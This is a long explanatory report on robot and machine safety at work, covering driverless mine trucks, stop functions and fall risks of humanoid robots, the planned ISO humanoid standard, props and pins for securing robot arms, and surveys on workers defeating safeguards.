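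DMIRS told mines to review how people board driverless trucks. Mines should base boarding on the manufacturer's recommendations, train and assess staff, and observe them doing it. They should assess the risk before letting staff override safety controls. They should also define the states in which people may approach a truck, and make sure people at the truck can recognize them. DMIRS also asked for robust networks, and suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle, so that nobody has to climb aboard.

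The state's code of practice had not settled what a safe state is. Its glossary counts a machine as safe, whether running or shut down, if a hazardous event is unlikely while autonomous activity continues. A truck driving along an empty road could meet this definition, but the definition does not help a mechanic decide when to climb onto a machine.

### Entries in 2025 and 2026, and the rules that apply

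People still enter autonomous zones without protection. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly incident report* (2025) lists a worker who did so in July 2025, and the province's August and October reports each list another. The worker in the October report entered without proper lockout. Unauthorized vehicles entered autonomous zones in November 2025, early 2026 and spring 2026.

All six incidents happened at surface operations. Comparable public reports from underground mines are hard to find, possibly because a tunnel has few entrances and each has a barrier. Mines may also stop production when someone trips a barrier underground without reporting it to a regulator as an incident.

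Surface mines often mark their zones only in software, which depends on people entering the right information. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a mine where driverless trucks drove into areas that crews were using because drivers of light vehicles had forgotten to lock those areas in the system. A light curtain across a tunnel does not depend on anyone's memory, although the search before a restart does.

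The Western Australian code addresses the hazard of restarting too early by making it a reportable incident if a machine starts without an all-clear in place, even if nobody is nearby. The code excludes underground coal mines and is partly based on an older law. New work health and safety laws replaced that law's safety provisions on March 31, 2022, according to DMIRS's *Mines safety significant incident reports*.

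In New South Wales, mine operators must notify the regulator if a machine starts unintentionally or fails to stop. In its 2020 guideline, the regulator tells them to assume that an unintended meeting between an autonomous machine and a person could be fatal. The NSW Resources Regulator's fact sheet *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five controls that the regulator's assessments will focus on to prevent collisions involving autonomous equipment: mine layout, separation of people from machines, collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and effective isolation with verification. Isolation with verification would have protected the two truck operators in Western Australia, whatever they believed about the network.

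## Stopping robots that fall over without power

Cutting the power makes a haul truck or a mine loader safe to approach, because a machine on wheels generally stays where it is. A humanoid on two legs falls over without power, because it needs its motors to constantly correct its balance. People in the industry worry about this, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, in which a safety engineer warns that a humanoid without power can crush somebody.

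Ding and colleagues call the problem the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine becomes harmless when it loses power. A welding arm held by its brakes, for example, stays still even if its computer has crashed. Standards for stop functions assume that machines behave this way, but a walking humanoid does not. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which lasts only while the battery, sensors, motors and balancing software all keep working. If any of them fails, the robot can fall on somebody, even after a successful stop.

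The robots are also getting heavier. Digit 5, the newest humanoid from the US company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 meters tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its center of mass is 0.9 meters above the floor, a fall releases up to about 1,100 joules, compared with about 0.3 joules in a collision with the slowed soldering arm from the Neuromeka trial. Only part of the fall's energy would reach a person, but a worker in a narrow aisle has little room to step clear, and the fallen robot could block the way out.

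A fixed arm is nearly always safer if it stops sooner, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can topple. It can stop quickly with both feet on the floor, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step and regain its balance first. Designers therefore have to plan for stops that begin mid-step.

### A stop command sent by radio

The cell that Ding and colleagues built at Siemens measures 3 by 1.5 meters. A G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, picks up a one-inch cube at one station, walks to another and drops it. Conveyors close off most of the perimeter, and the light curtain guards the open side.

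The light curtain and an emergency stop button are wired to the safety controller in the usual way, but the cell has no contactors to cut the motors' power. Instead, the controller sends a stop command over a wireless link to a program on the robot's own computer, which makes the walking software halt the robot and keep it standing. The robot may not move again until an operator has cleared the cell and confirmed this on a panel. If the link is lost for 192 milliseconds, the robot halts by itself, as a mine loader does when it loses its heartbeat signal.

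| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4–10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller decides | 15–40 ms | Measured |
| Stop command crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured, limit is a setting |
| Robot's computer receives the command | 5–20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a stand | 0.3–1.0 s | Measured |

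The researchers put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the table's upper values only if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds, the longest delay they measured. If the link fails at the wrong moment, the robot may not react until the 192 milliseconds are up, and the total rises to about 1.27 seconds. A person walks another quarter of a meter in that extra time.

To test the loss of contact, the researchers switched off the wireless access point, disconnected the antenna, unplugged the cable to the access point, and stopped the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials, the G1 stayed upright and reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

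The result is encouraging, but twelve trials without a fall are still compatible with a true fall rate as high as 22 percent. The slowest trial also took longer than the expected maximum of about 1.2 seconds, which is the 192-millisecond time limit plus a stop of at most 1.0 second. The G1 may therefore sometimes need more than 1.0 second to stop. Ding and colleagues leave a full set of stopping distances and a count of how often the system stops without cause to a later study.

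They tentatively compare the stop to category 1. But the G1's power stays on as long as it has to balance, which is closer to category 2 and would rule the stop out as an emergency stop. So even the stop's category is unsettled.

### More distance than the cell has

With a stopping time of 1.1 seconds and a walking speed of 1.6 meters per second, the older formula for placing a light curtain gives a distance of 1.76 meters, before any allowance for reach. The cell is only 1.5 meters deep, so someone who walks through the curtain could get to the back before the robot is certain to have stopped. A stopping time of 1.27 seconds increases the distance to 2.04 meters. The fixed arm in the earlier example needed 0.64 meters.

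A humanoid can also walk toward the person. At half a meter per second, it would cover up to 0.55 meters in 1.1 seconds, which raises the required distance to about 2.3 meters. Ding and colleagues propose limiting the robot's speed and the points it may walk to. They present the distance as a bounded estimate, not a certified distance.

If the robot can reach the open edge of the cell, a curtain 1.76 meters in front of that edge would add 5.3 square meters of floor to a 4.5-square-meter cell. A gate that stays locked until the robot has stopped moving would need much less room because nobody could enter before then, but it would not help a person who is already inside.

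### The link without a failure rate

In Siemens's worked example of an emergency stop, the last components are a pair of contactors. Contactors wear out in a well-understood way, so engineers can calculate the pair's failure rate from the number of switching cycles a contactor lasts and the share of its failures that are dangerous, taking into account that the controller checks both contactors.

In the humanoid cell, the receiving program and the balancing software replace the contactors, and neither has a known failure rate. The receiving program runs on an ordinary computer that lacks the self-checks of a safety controller. The balancing software is proprietary, and its behavior under faults is not established. Its success also depends on the robot's posture at that moment, and no standard for humanoids specifies how to test it.

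Falls during stops can pose a greater risk than failures in the rest of the safety system. If a humanoid fell in one of every 10,000 stops and people interrupted it ten times an hour, it would fall about once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times as often as PL d allows a dangerous failure. Not every fall would hit someone, but a better light curtain would barely reduce the total risk.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company first relied on a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication between the controller and the robot failed, the robot fell. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings its Digit robot to a controlled halt before cutting power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller meets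 PL d. That rating covers the controller's safety functions, but Digit still depends on its legs and balance control to come to a halt.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If a humanoid cannot stop safely at every moment, engineers need to know which moments are dangerous. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask whether the robot would get through the stop if somebody pressed the button right now. Their method, PRISM, trains a neural network to answer that question continuously while the robot works. The network estimates

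V(x) = P(the robot reaches a stable stand within the time limit, with no failure on the way | the stop begins in state x)

x describes the robot at that instant, including its posture and position. A stable stand means both feet on the floor and the arms in a set position. A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. V is specific to one stopping program, so changing the program changes its value. The engineers choose a threshold and treat the robot as stoppable while V is at or above it.

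Measuring V on a real robot would mean stopping it thousands of times and letting it crash. The researchers instead recorded the robot's states during normal work, loaded them into a simulator and started the stopping program from each one. They labeled a state 1 if the simulated robot reached its stand without incident and 0 otherwise. With enough of these labels, a network learns to estimate the probability of a successful stop from how often stops succeed from similar states.

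A robot can stop easily from most states, so sampling states evenly yields little information about the difficult ones. PRISM trains a first network on three recorded runs of the task. It then finds the kinds of states where the network is least accurate, samples those more densely from three new runs, and trains again. After 17 rounds beyond the first, it had used 54 runs in total.

The researchers tested the method on a G1 that carried an object from a conveyor cart to another place and released it. The table shows how often the network was right about states from which a stop would fail ("unsafe") and states from which it would succeed ("safe").

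| Test | Training runs | Training states | Unsafe states recognized | Safe states recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 78.3% | 96.4% |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 94.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 93.3% | 77.3% |

PRISM mainly reduces simulation work. With the same runs, it needed about 40 percent fewer states than sampling evenly and recognized about as many unsafe ones.

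On the real robot, the network missed about one unsafe state in 17 and raised a false alarm in three of every ten safe ones, so a robot that halted at each alarm would get little done. The hardware test covered only five runs, and its labels also seem to come from simulated stops, since the researchers label recorded states by replaying them in the simulator. If so, the test shows that the network can handle real sensor data, but not that the real robot would have stopped as predicted.

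Most of the unsafe stops weren't falls. Typically, the legs stood still while the arms hit something on the way to their final position. The stopping program ignores the robot's surroundings, so the network learned mainly where the conveyor was in the way. This is useful in a cramped cell, but the mid-step stop that worries Ding and colleagues remains largely untested.

When the researchers raised the friction of the surfaces, the share of unsafe states that the network recognized fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent. Changing the damping or strength of the simulated joints hardly affected the results. On a grippier surface, the feet cannot slide a little as the robot brakes, so it tips over them. A new rubber mat in front of a workstation could have a similar effect, but people may not think of it as a change to the safety system.

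### Why the estimate is not a certificate

Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2, the IEC's counterpart to PL d. They reason that a reliability above 99 percent satisfies SIL 2, and at a strict threshold their network recognized 99.38 percent of unsafe states in simulation. At that threshold, it recognized only 62 percent of safe states.

A 99 percent success rate is enough for SIL 2 only if the function has to act about once a year or less. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose the robot enters an unsafe state ten times an hour. A network that fails to detect 0.62 percent of these states misses one about every 16 hours. Even if somebody needed a stop in only one of every thousand missed cases, there would be a dangerous failure about every 16,000 hours, some 60 times as often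 as SIL 2 allows.

The percentage also covers only the prediction. A certified function includes the computer that runs the network, the stopping program that acts on the prediction, and the behavior of both when something breaks. Three Siemens researchers worked on both this study and the later, more cautious one on the humanoid cell, which concludes that a learned monitor may reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure rates that certification requires.

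A warning can also come too late, because the stop that the monitor triggers is likely to fail once V is low. The threshold therefore has to leave a margin, which causes more false alarms. Sun and colleagues suggest adding recovery movements that first bring the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

The monitor looks more useful as a design tool. In the G1's task, the risk was low while the robot walked but rose sharply when it picked up and put down the object. An engineer could move the conveyor or choose a different final position for the arms, then repeat the simulated stops to see whether the dangerous moments are gone.

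### The planned standard

No existing safety standard fits these machines. According to the proposal for a new one, which the British trade association MTA links to, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February 2026 that ISO had approved the project in May 2025, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish the standard around May 2028. The standard defines these robots by how they balance because the industry could not easily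 agree on what a humanoid is. The definition also covers four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

The text is now a committee draft under consultation, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. After the committee reviews the draft, ISO's 89 voting member countries will vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Germany and the European standards body are already preparing to adopt it. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives March 2, 2026 as the start date of that project.

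The standard will still leave some gaps once it is published. Part 1 deals with the robot itself. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating it into a workplace, where an employer would look for guidance on laying out a cell like the one at Siemens. The draft does not cover the hazards of underground use, although Mint reports that Noble Machines, a Californian company, is developing a two-legged robot for mines among other places. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. That could leave out some current humanoids, since many still need a person to steer them remotely.

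The US has no rules of its own for humanoids either. In November 2026, NIOSH asked the public which humanoid hazards deserve the most attention, which tests would show how safe the robots are in realistic conditions, and which safety controls should come first. *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that comments are open until February 22, 2027, and that the notice proposes no new rules.

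### How factories separate humanoids from people

For now, factories mostly rely on physical barriers. Agility says that every humanoid it has deployed works behind them. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the company's experience covers nine customer sites and more than 65,000 hours of operation.

A wall protects people outside it without requiring them to notice anything or act in time. It has to withstand a falling robot or stand farther away than the robot can reach when it falls. The main drawback is the space that walls take up. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told the same outlet that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those figures are in feet, the 150 enclosures would take up about 2,800 square meters.

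With Digit 5, Agility is trying to do without the walls. When the robot's sensors detect a person, it can move around the person, stop or sit down, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone comes too close. Lights and sounds signal its movements. Agility expects to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027 and to sell the robot generally by the end of 2027, so the robot's safety around people in daily work is still unproven.

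The 65,000 hours offer limited reassurance because earlier Digits worked them behind barriers. Even if no dangerous failure had occurred in that time, the record could show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours. Makers told Mint they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid, but few people have worked within reach of one.

Sitting down is the most promising of Digit 5's responses for a confined workplace. In a narrow aisle, the robot may have no room to move around a worker, and standing still leaves it balancing beside them. A seated robot has less far to fall, but it still blocks the aisle, and its sensors must detect the worker early enough for it to sit down. To meet the fifth condition, it must also stay seated until the worker has gone, even if the sensors stop detecting them.

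Some manufacturers try to make the fall less dangerous. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, folds up on the spot instead of toppling sideways. This could protect a bystander, but not someone crouching at its feet.

Others avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and one of its founders says the robot will not fall. If that holds when the robot carries a load at full reach, Dexmate can use contactors and ordinary stops. For flat factory floors, where legs offer little advantage, wheels seem the better choice.

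A standing humanoid would also fall if a technician locked out its power for maintenance. Before lockout, the robot has to sit or lie securely, or somebody has to support it with a tether or by hand.

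## Physically securing a robot: blocks, straps, tethers and hands

Physically securing a robot means preventing it from moving by mechanical means such as blocks, pins, chocks, straps or tethers. For example, a tether can keep a humanoid upright during maintenance. Securing restrains the robot's body but does not affect its power supply or software. Makers and employers provide some of these devices, and workers improvise others. People also sometimes try to hold a moving robot with their hands, which is far more dangerous because they have to stay within its reach.

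### Devices that belong to the job

A lock on the main switch does not hold up a raised arm or keep a spring compressed, so lockout also requires workers to release stored energy or block the parts it could move. Workers usually put a steel pin through a joint to keep it from turning and a stand under a raised arm to carry its weight. For shipping, makers often bolt the arm into a folded position with a transport bracket, which technicians can refit before they take the arm apart. Chocks stop a parked vehicle from rolling down a slope. An overhead tether catches a humanoid that loses its balance, though the robot can still swing its arms.

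A lawsuit over an injury at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, involves a robot's stored energy. On July 22, 2023, according to Manufacturing Dive, a robotics technician was helping an engineer take apart a Fanuc robot when the arm struck the technician, allegedly throwing him to the floor and knocking him unconscious. The Independent's *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million after assembly-line robot knocks him* quotes the complaint, which says the engineer was trying to remove the motor at the robot's base when the arm released with its own power and the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3,600 kilograms).

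A counterbalance offsets much of a robot arm's weight, and the motor and its brake hold the remaining force. On many arms the brake is built into the motor, so removing the motor also removes the brake. The counterbalance may then drive the arm upward, and a stand underneath would not stop it. *Tesla Assembly-Line Robot Lawsuit Raises Major Safety Questions* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports a technician's allegation that Tesla failed to secure a robot properly. If the complaint describes the mechanics correctly, locking the main switch would not have been enough, and someone also had to fix the arm in place or take the load off the counterbalance first.

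Heavy parts are just as dangerous in machines that are not robots. In February 2016, a 4,000-pound ram crushed a 57-year-old maintenance worker inside a machine that makes sand cores at a foundry in Warrensburg, Missouri. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Maintenance technician crushed fatally when 4,000 pound machine part unintentionally moves* (2016) reports that the employer had not used lockout devices or other procedures to prevent the ram from moving. The worker had been with the company for 40 years, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

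A few robots secure themselves as part of their work. ROWER, a Spanish-designed robot from the 1990s that welds inside ship hulls, is a walking platform about 1.2 meters long with a commercial welding arm on top. According to Saunders, *ROWER, ROWER, ROWER Your Boat*, it holds itself in place while welding by pressing four piston-like feet against the ribs on the floor and ceiling of the hull. To move on, it retracts one foot at a time, steps to the next set of ribs and extends the pistons again.

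The bracing steadies the platform but leaves the arm free to move, so a welder standing beside it would still need a stop function. The only passage between ship blocks is a small manhole, so workers take ROWER apart, carry the pieces through and rebuild it on the other side, which takes about an hour. Although the robot keeps people out of the cramped hull during welding, they have to go back in each time it moves to another block. They also need to support the platform before they release the pistons, because its feet then lose their grip.

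### What a prop has to carry

The following figures are illustrative. A robot arm weighs 200 kilograms, stretches out horizontally, and has its center of mass 1 meter from the joint that raises it. Gravity turns the arm downward around that joint with a torque (turning force) of

200 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1 m = 1,962 newton-meters

A worker puts a prop under the arm 1.5 meters from the joint. If the brake releases, the prop carries 1,962 newton-meters ÷ 1.5 meters, or about 1,310 newtons, roughly the weight of 133 kilograms.

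If somebody then restores the power and the motor pushes the arm down with another 5,000 newton-meters, the total torque rises to 6,962 newton-meters. The load on the prop rises to about 4,640 newtons, three and a half times the load with the power off. With the power on or off, a prop closer to the joint has to carry more because it has less leverage.

| Distance from joint to prop | Load with the power off | Load with the motor pushing down |
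|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1,310 N | 4,640 N |
| 1.0 m | 1,960 N | 6,960 N |
| 0.5 m | 3,920 N | 13,920 N |

Suppose the prop is a straight wooden pole 1.5 meters long and 32 millimeters thick, about the size of a shovel handle. By the standard buckling formula, it would buckle at roughly 2,300 newtons. It would therefore hold the arm for hours with the power off, but give way as soon as the motor pushed. The worker cannot see this in advance, since the prop looks equally solid in both cases.

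A gap between arm and prop is also dangerous. If the arm drops 5 millimeters before it lands on the prop, and the prop and floor give by half a millimeter under the arm's resting weight, the peak load is about 5.6 times the resting load, or 7,300 newtons. That is more than the motor adds, and it can happen with the power off. Slack in a tether has the same effect. If a tether stretches 5 millimeters under the weight of a 129-kilogram humanoid, and the robot falls 10 centimeters before the tether goes tight, the peak pull could exceed 9,000 newtons. Tethers should have as little slack as the work allows.

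A prop also blocks only downward movement. The motor in the example can lift the arm, since its 5,000 newton-meters exceeds the 1,962 needed. If it did, the prop would fall over and nothing would support the arm when it came back down. A prop does little to stop sideways movement either, and most industrial arms can swing around their base.

A pin through the joint holds in both directions, but because it sits close to the axis, it carries a much larger force. At 20 centimeters from the axis, the powered arm would load it with about 34,800 newtons, the weight of three and a half tonnes. A 20-millimeter steel pin supported at both ends can take that. The robot's maker would have to confirm whether the casting around the hole can too, so a technician should not drill their own pin hole. A pin also secures only one joint, and most industrial arms have six.

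For these reasons, a worker who secures a robot also has to isolate it. If the worker locks out the power before fitting the prop, the motor cannot add its force, and the prop only has to carry the load in the middle column. The prop is still needed to hold the weight, which the lock does not affect.

### Straps, wedges and parked vehicles

A worker might improvise with ordinary objects, such as by lashing a robot's arm to a fence post with a cargo strap, wedging timber under a gripper, kicking a block under the wheel of a driverless cart, or parking a forklift across the cart's path.

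Polyester cargo straps can stretch by several percent under load, so a 2-meter strap may let a robot arm move 10 centimeters, enough to crush a hand against a fixture. Fence posts are built to keep people out and may not withstand the pull of a robot strapped to them. A cart with enough motor power can push a loose wedge along a smooth floor or climb over a low one.

A parked vehicle may stop a small cart, which usually halts by itself at an obstacle, but it cannot stop a mine loader. If a 40-tonne loader hits a 2-tonne pickup at 2 meters per second and the two move on together, the loader loses only about 5 percent of its speed. The bulldozer in the New South Wales collision kept pushing even against an excavator, which is far heavier than a pickup. In a narrow tunnel, the parked vehicle may also block the only way out.

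Clear accounts of workers tying, propping or chocking an autonomous robot are hard to find in accident reports, union material or studies of factory life, but this is weak evidence that the practice is rare. OSHA lists each robot accident in its database with a date, an industry code and a one-line description such as "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm". The list has no field for a strap or a block, so counting such cases would require reading every investigation. If a prop holds, there is no accident to report, and a worker who improvised one against the rules has good reason not to mention it.

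Without such records, nobody can say how common improvised securing is, how often it fails, or whether it prevents more injuries than it causes. Engineers can still calculate whether a particular prop is too weak.

A solid stand would probably have held up the forks of the driverless forklift that killed the dock coordinator, since forks generally descend under their own weight. The main drawback is that he would have had to place the stand under the forks of a vehicle that could move at any moment, and do so again for every scrap of plastic. Pressing the emergency stop was quicker, and he could do it from the side.

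### Holding a moving machine

People try to control a machine by hand when they have no other control or cannot find it, often because somebody is already in danger. In the Nebraska accident of June 1999, a platform weighing about 300 pounds came down 10 to 15 feet and crushed the machine operator. According to NIOSH, a coworker went to cut the power so that the others could free the operator, but could not get the platform to go back up. The others tried to push it off him by hand and failed. It moved only after somebody cycled the main controls, and the victim then fell.

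Several adults can usually lift 300 pounds, so they may have failed here because a drive or brake was holding the platform. Before anyone releases a brake to free a trapped person, somebody has to support both the machine and the person.

Holding a machine that is still running is harder. Four strong people could carry the dead weight of the arm in the example, at about 33 kilograms each, but with the motor pushing down, each would have to carry nearly 120. Many robots also resist being held, because the control system raises the motor force to close any gap between the arm's actual and planned positions. The robot therefore pushes back harder as people pull harder. Collaborative arms stop or yield when they detect unusual resistance, so they are the only common type that a person can reasonably expect to stop by hand.

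A video that spread in March 2026 shows restaurant employees trying to restrain a humanoid robot by hand. Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*, places the incident a few weeks earlier in Cupertino, California, where the robot was dancing for customers. It was too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. One employee grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three repeatedly ducked to avoid its arms, but nobody was hurt. The robot carried on for another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying before breaking out in dance*.

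Accounts of the cause differ. Ngo cites an employee who said that someone had accidentally activated a more vigorous dance mode. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that Haidilao, the restaurant chain, told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said that the movements were preprogrammed, and that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request and the limited space affected its performance.

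Both accounts are compatible with a robot that followed its program correctly in a space too small for it. That would make the missing stop more worrying, because no repair would have prevented a repeat. The staff noticed the danger immediately and were willing to act, but the control they were looking for was in a phone app. The American Bazaar suggests the robot may have had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to use.

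The restaurant incident is a rare public record of several people trying to restrain a humanoid in a tight space. Even three people could not keep its arms still, and they had to stand within its reach the whole time. An emergency button on the robot's back would have been quicker, although the person holding the robot might then have had to take its weight. This was an entertainment robot that spilled some sauce. A warehouse humanoid would be heavier, and the employer would have to train the people around it.

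### What workers do when a robot misbehaves

Research on factory work describes a lot of informal control, but very little of it restrains the machine. The largest of these studies, *Matilda is Lazy Today* (Goštautaitė, Liubertė and colleagues, 2026), draws on 133 interviews with people who use, build or install industrial robots in Europe. Of these interviews, 123 took place in 2018 and 2019 and ten in 2025. Nearly all came from two companies, a furniture maker and an electronics maker. Most of the robots were arms in safety cages, and all of these arms needed a human operator.

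Operators gave the robots names, praised them, scolded them and asked them nicely to work. Some swore at them, and there were accounts of people hitting them. Workers also changed conditions around the robots, for example by arranging parts so the robots could handle them better. Goštautaitė and colleagues found that these habits helped workers feel in control and kept daily stress down, but that scolding did not directly fix a fault.

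Of these habits, only arranging the parts affects what a robot does. It can prevent jams, which gives workers fewer reasons to enter the cage. The other habits change how the worker feels about the machine, and a worker who wrongly feels in control may take risks. One operator said the robots settled down "when it's the mother (that's me) who comes closer". An operator who believes this has a reason to approach a robot that is behaving oddly, when it would be safer to stay back. Other workers were less trusting, and a maintenance worker warned that a robot can become unpredictable and knock a person out.

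Pay also discourages workers from securing robots. Downtime reduced workers' bonuses at the companies studied, so anyone who stopped a robot and fixed it in place for a proper repair could lose money. One operator described returning from a break to find the line stopped and colleagues pulling out a stuck pack. The findings do not mention anyone tying or propping a robot. The cages may partly explain this, as may the study's aim of understanding how people relate to robots.

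Cameras could reveal habits that people do not mention in interviews. *Thing Ethnography in a Factory* (Cho, Seo and colleagues, 2026) followed collaborative robots in one small factory for 18 days, using short, automatically recorded video clips. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, the robots took on three roles: frontline operator, care receiver and scapegoating manager. The care receiver role suggests that people had to tend the robots as well as work beside them. However, the researchers did not interview the workers and had little chance to observe them in person. Even if a clip showed somebody wedging a robot's arm, it would not reveal whether that person thought the arm was safe.

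Workers may have few other ways to influence a collaborative robot. For *Working with Bounded Collaboration*, Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) examined 115 case studies of companies using these robots and interviewed 14 manufacturers and users. They found that the robots often reduced workers to supporting the machine. Earlier research they reviewed found that workers rarely interacted with the robots directly, and then mostly to press start or stop. If those are the only recognized choices, a worker who wants to hold the arm in a certain position for a minute has to improvise.

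Clausnitzer, Schulz-Schaeffer and Kleine-Berkenbusch, sociologists at the Technical University of Berlin, have studied how people improvise when a robot blocks the planned course of the work. Their paper, *Employee Repair Practices in the Use of Care and Collaborative Industrial Robots*, draws on more than 30 interviews from factories and nursing homes. By "repair" they mean getting the work moving again, whether or not anybody fixes the robot. A repair in this sense can succeed while the cause of the fault remains and a colleague is still inside the cell. Propping up an arm to finish a batch, for example, counts as a repair even though it may create a new hazard.

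### When a block is worth using

The best argument for physical securing is that it works without anyone else's cooperation. In the December 2024 accident, a pin strong enough to resist the motor would have held the joint when a coworker reset the robot, although other joints might still have moved. A pin also stays in place during software faults and lost radio contact. Anyone who walks up to the machine can see it, and the worker at risk can fit it personally and check it at any time.

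These advantages depend on knowing that the device is strong enough, which is rarely possible with an improvised one. The shovel handle in the example passes every test a worker would think of, such as leaning on the arm, but fails when the motor starts. A weak prop that people trust can be more dangerous than no prop, because they will put their heads under an arm they would otherwise avoid.

Fitting the device may also be the most dangerous part of the job, since somebody has to work close to parts of an unsecured machine that could move. To avoid much of this danger, the worker should first lower the arm onto a rest or the floor, if it can still move, then lock out the power, and only then approach. An arm that already lies on its rest cannot fall and may not need a prop.

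Workers have to remove the device before the restart as reliably as they fit it before the work. A forgotten pin can snap or damage the joint when the motor starts, and a prop can fly out. Marking each device with its user's name, as workers do with personal locks, would show whom to ask. Securing doesn't help against a robot that is already moving toward somebody, since even a well-made pin takes time to fit.

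Physical securing helps with the last two of the five conditions. It can make a stopped machine safe and keep it safe, provided the power is locked out and the device can carry the load. It does not help anyone notice danger or gain time. Straps, timber and wedges from the workshop should not be the only thing between a person and a machine that still has power.

An improvised prop usually means that a job keeps coming up for which nobody has provided a stand, a pin or a resting position. Punishing the worker would probably lead people to hide the next prop, so it is better for the employer to ask the worker which position the arm has to hold and why, and then order a rated stand for that position.

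## Why safeguards are switched off at work

Workers who prop up a robot's arm are adding protection they weren't given, but the removal of protection is much better documented. Defeating a safeguard means making a protective device ineffective, temporarily or permanently. If someone defeats the interlock on a robot cell's gate, opening the gate no longer stops the robot, and the next person to enter may not know that.

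### How common it is

The first study of the problem came from the German accident insurers. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes its two questionnaires. Safety experts filled in the short one, mostly at training centers, and returned 940 copies. On average they estimated that 37 percent of protective devices in metalworking companies were out of action, 14 percent permanently and 23 percent temporarily. Inspectors filled in the longer one, with the machine operator's involvement, for 202 cases in which they found a defeated device during a visit or staff pointed one out.

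Those cases were all observed on machines where someone had already bypassed a safeguard, so they help explain why people do it but not how often. The 37 percent figure is an average of expert estimates. The full report, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), concluded that occupational safety had not dealt with the problem adequately.

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), the insurers' umbrella body, repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* is based on 839 people's answers to 16 questions. Just under 70 percent of the respondents were safety professionals. Respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, 10 percent permanently and 17.2 percent only for certain tasks.

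Of the respondents, 57 percent thought the practice had declined over ten years. The fall from 37 to 27 percent doesn't confirm this, because the older figure covers protective devices in metalworking and the newer one covers machines in every sector. Among wood and metal companies alone, the newer estimate is 39.6 percent of machines. That figure would tend to be higher than a count of devices, because a machine is included even if only one of its several devices is out of action. It is therefore unclear whether metalworking has improved.

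Both figures could be too high or too low. DGUV recruited people at safety fairs and seminars and through trade journals and social media, which probably attracted those who already cared about the subject. But a safety officer can easily miss a safeguard defeated for five minutes on a night shift.

Neither study reports results for robots separately. The closest evidence is the breakdown by type of safeguard, since most robot cells have a gate. In the newer survey, 45 percent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards such as interlocked gates. The share was 32 percent for fixed guards such as fences, and 15 percent for devices such as light curtains and pressure mats, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance.

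Performance levels leave out the chance that someone has defeated a safeguard, and even a rough estimate of that chance can change a safety calculation. An emergency stop circuit in a Siemens example has about a 0.13 percent chance of failing dangerously in 20 years of continuous running. At a random moment in those 20 years, the chance that it has already failed is about half that, or 0.064 percent. If 10 percent of robot cells had a permanently defeated gate, a worker would be about 150 times as likely to encounter a defeated gate as a circuit of that quality that had failed by itself.

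### Jobs that the guard gets in the way of

In the newer survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52 percent named setting up, and 51 percent named repair. DGUV explains that all three usually require someone to watch the machine move or to move it precisely. The 2006 study found the same pattern, and Lüken and colleagues report that workers could not use some special operating modes without defeating a safeguard. A poor view of the process was a major reason, and they found the problem on modern machines too.

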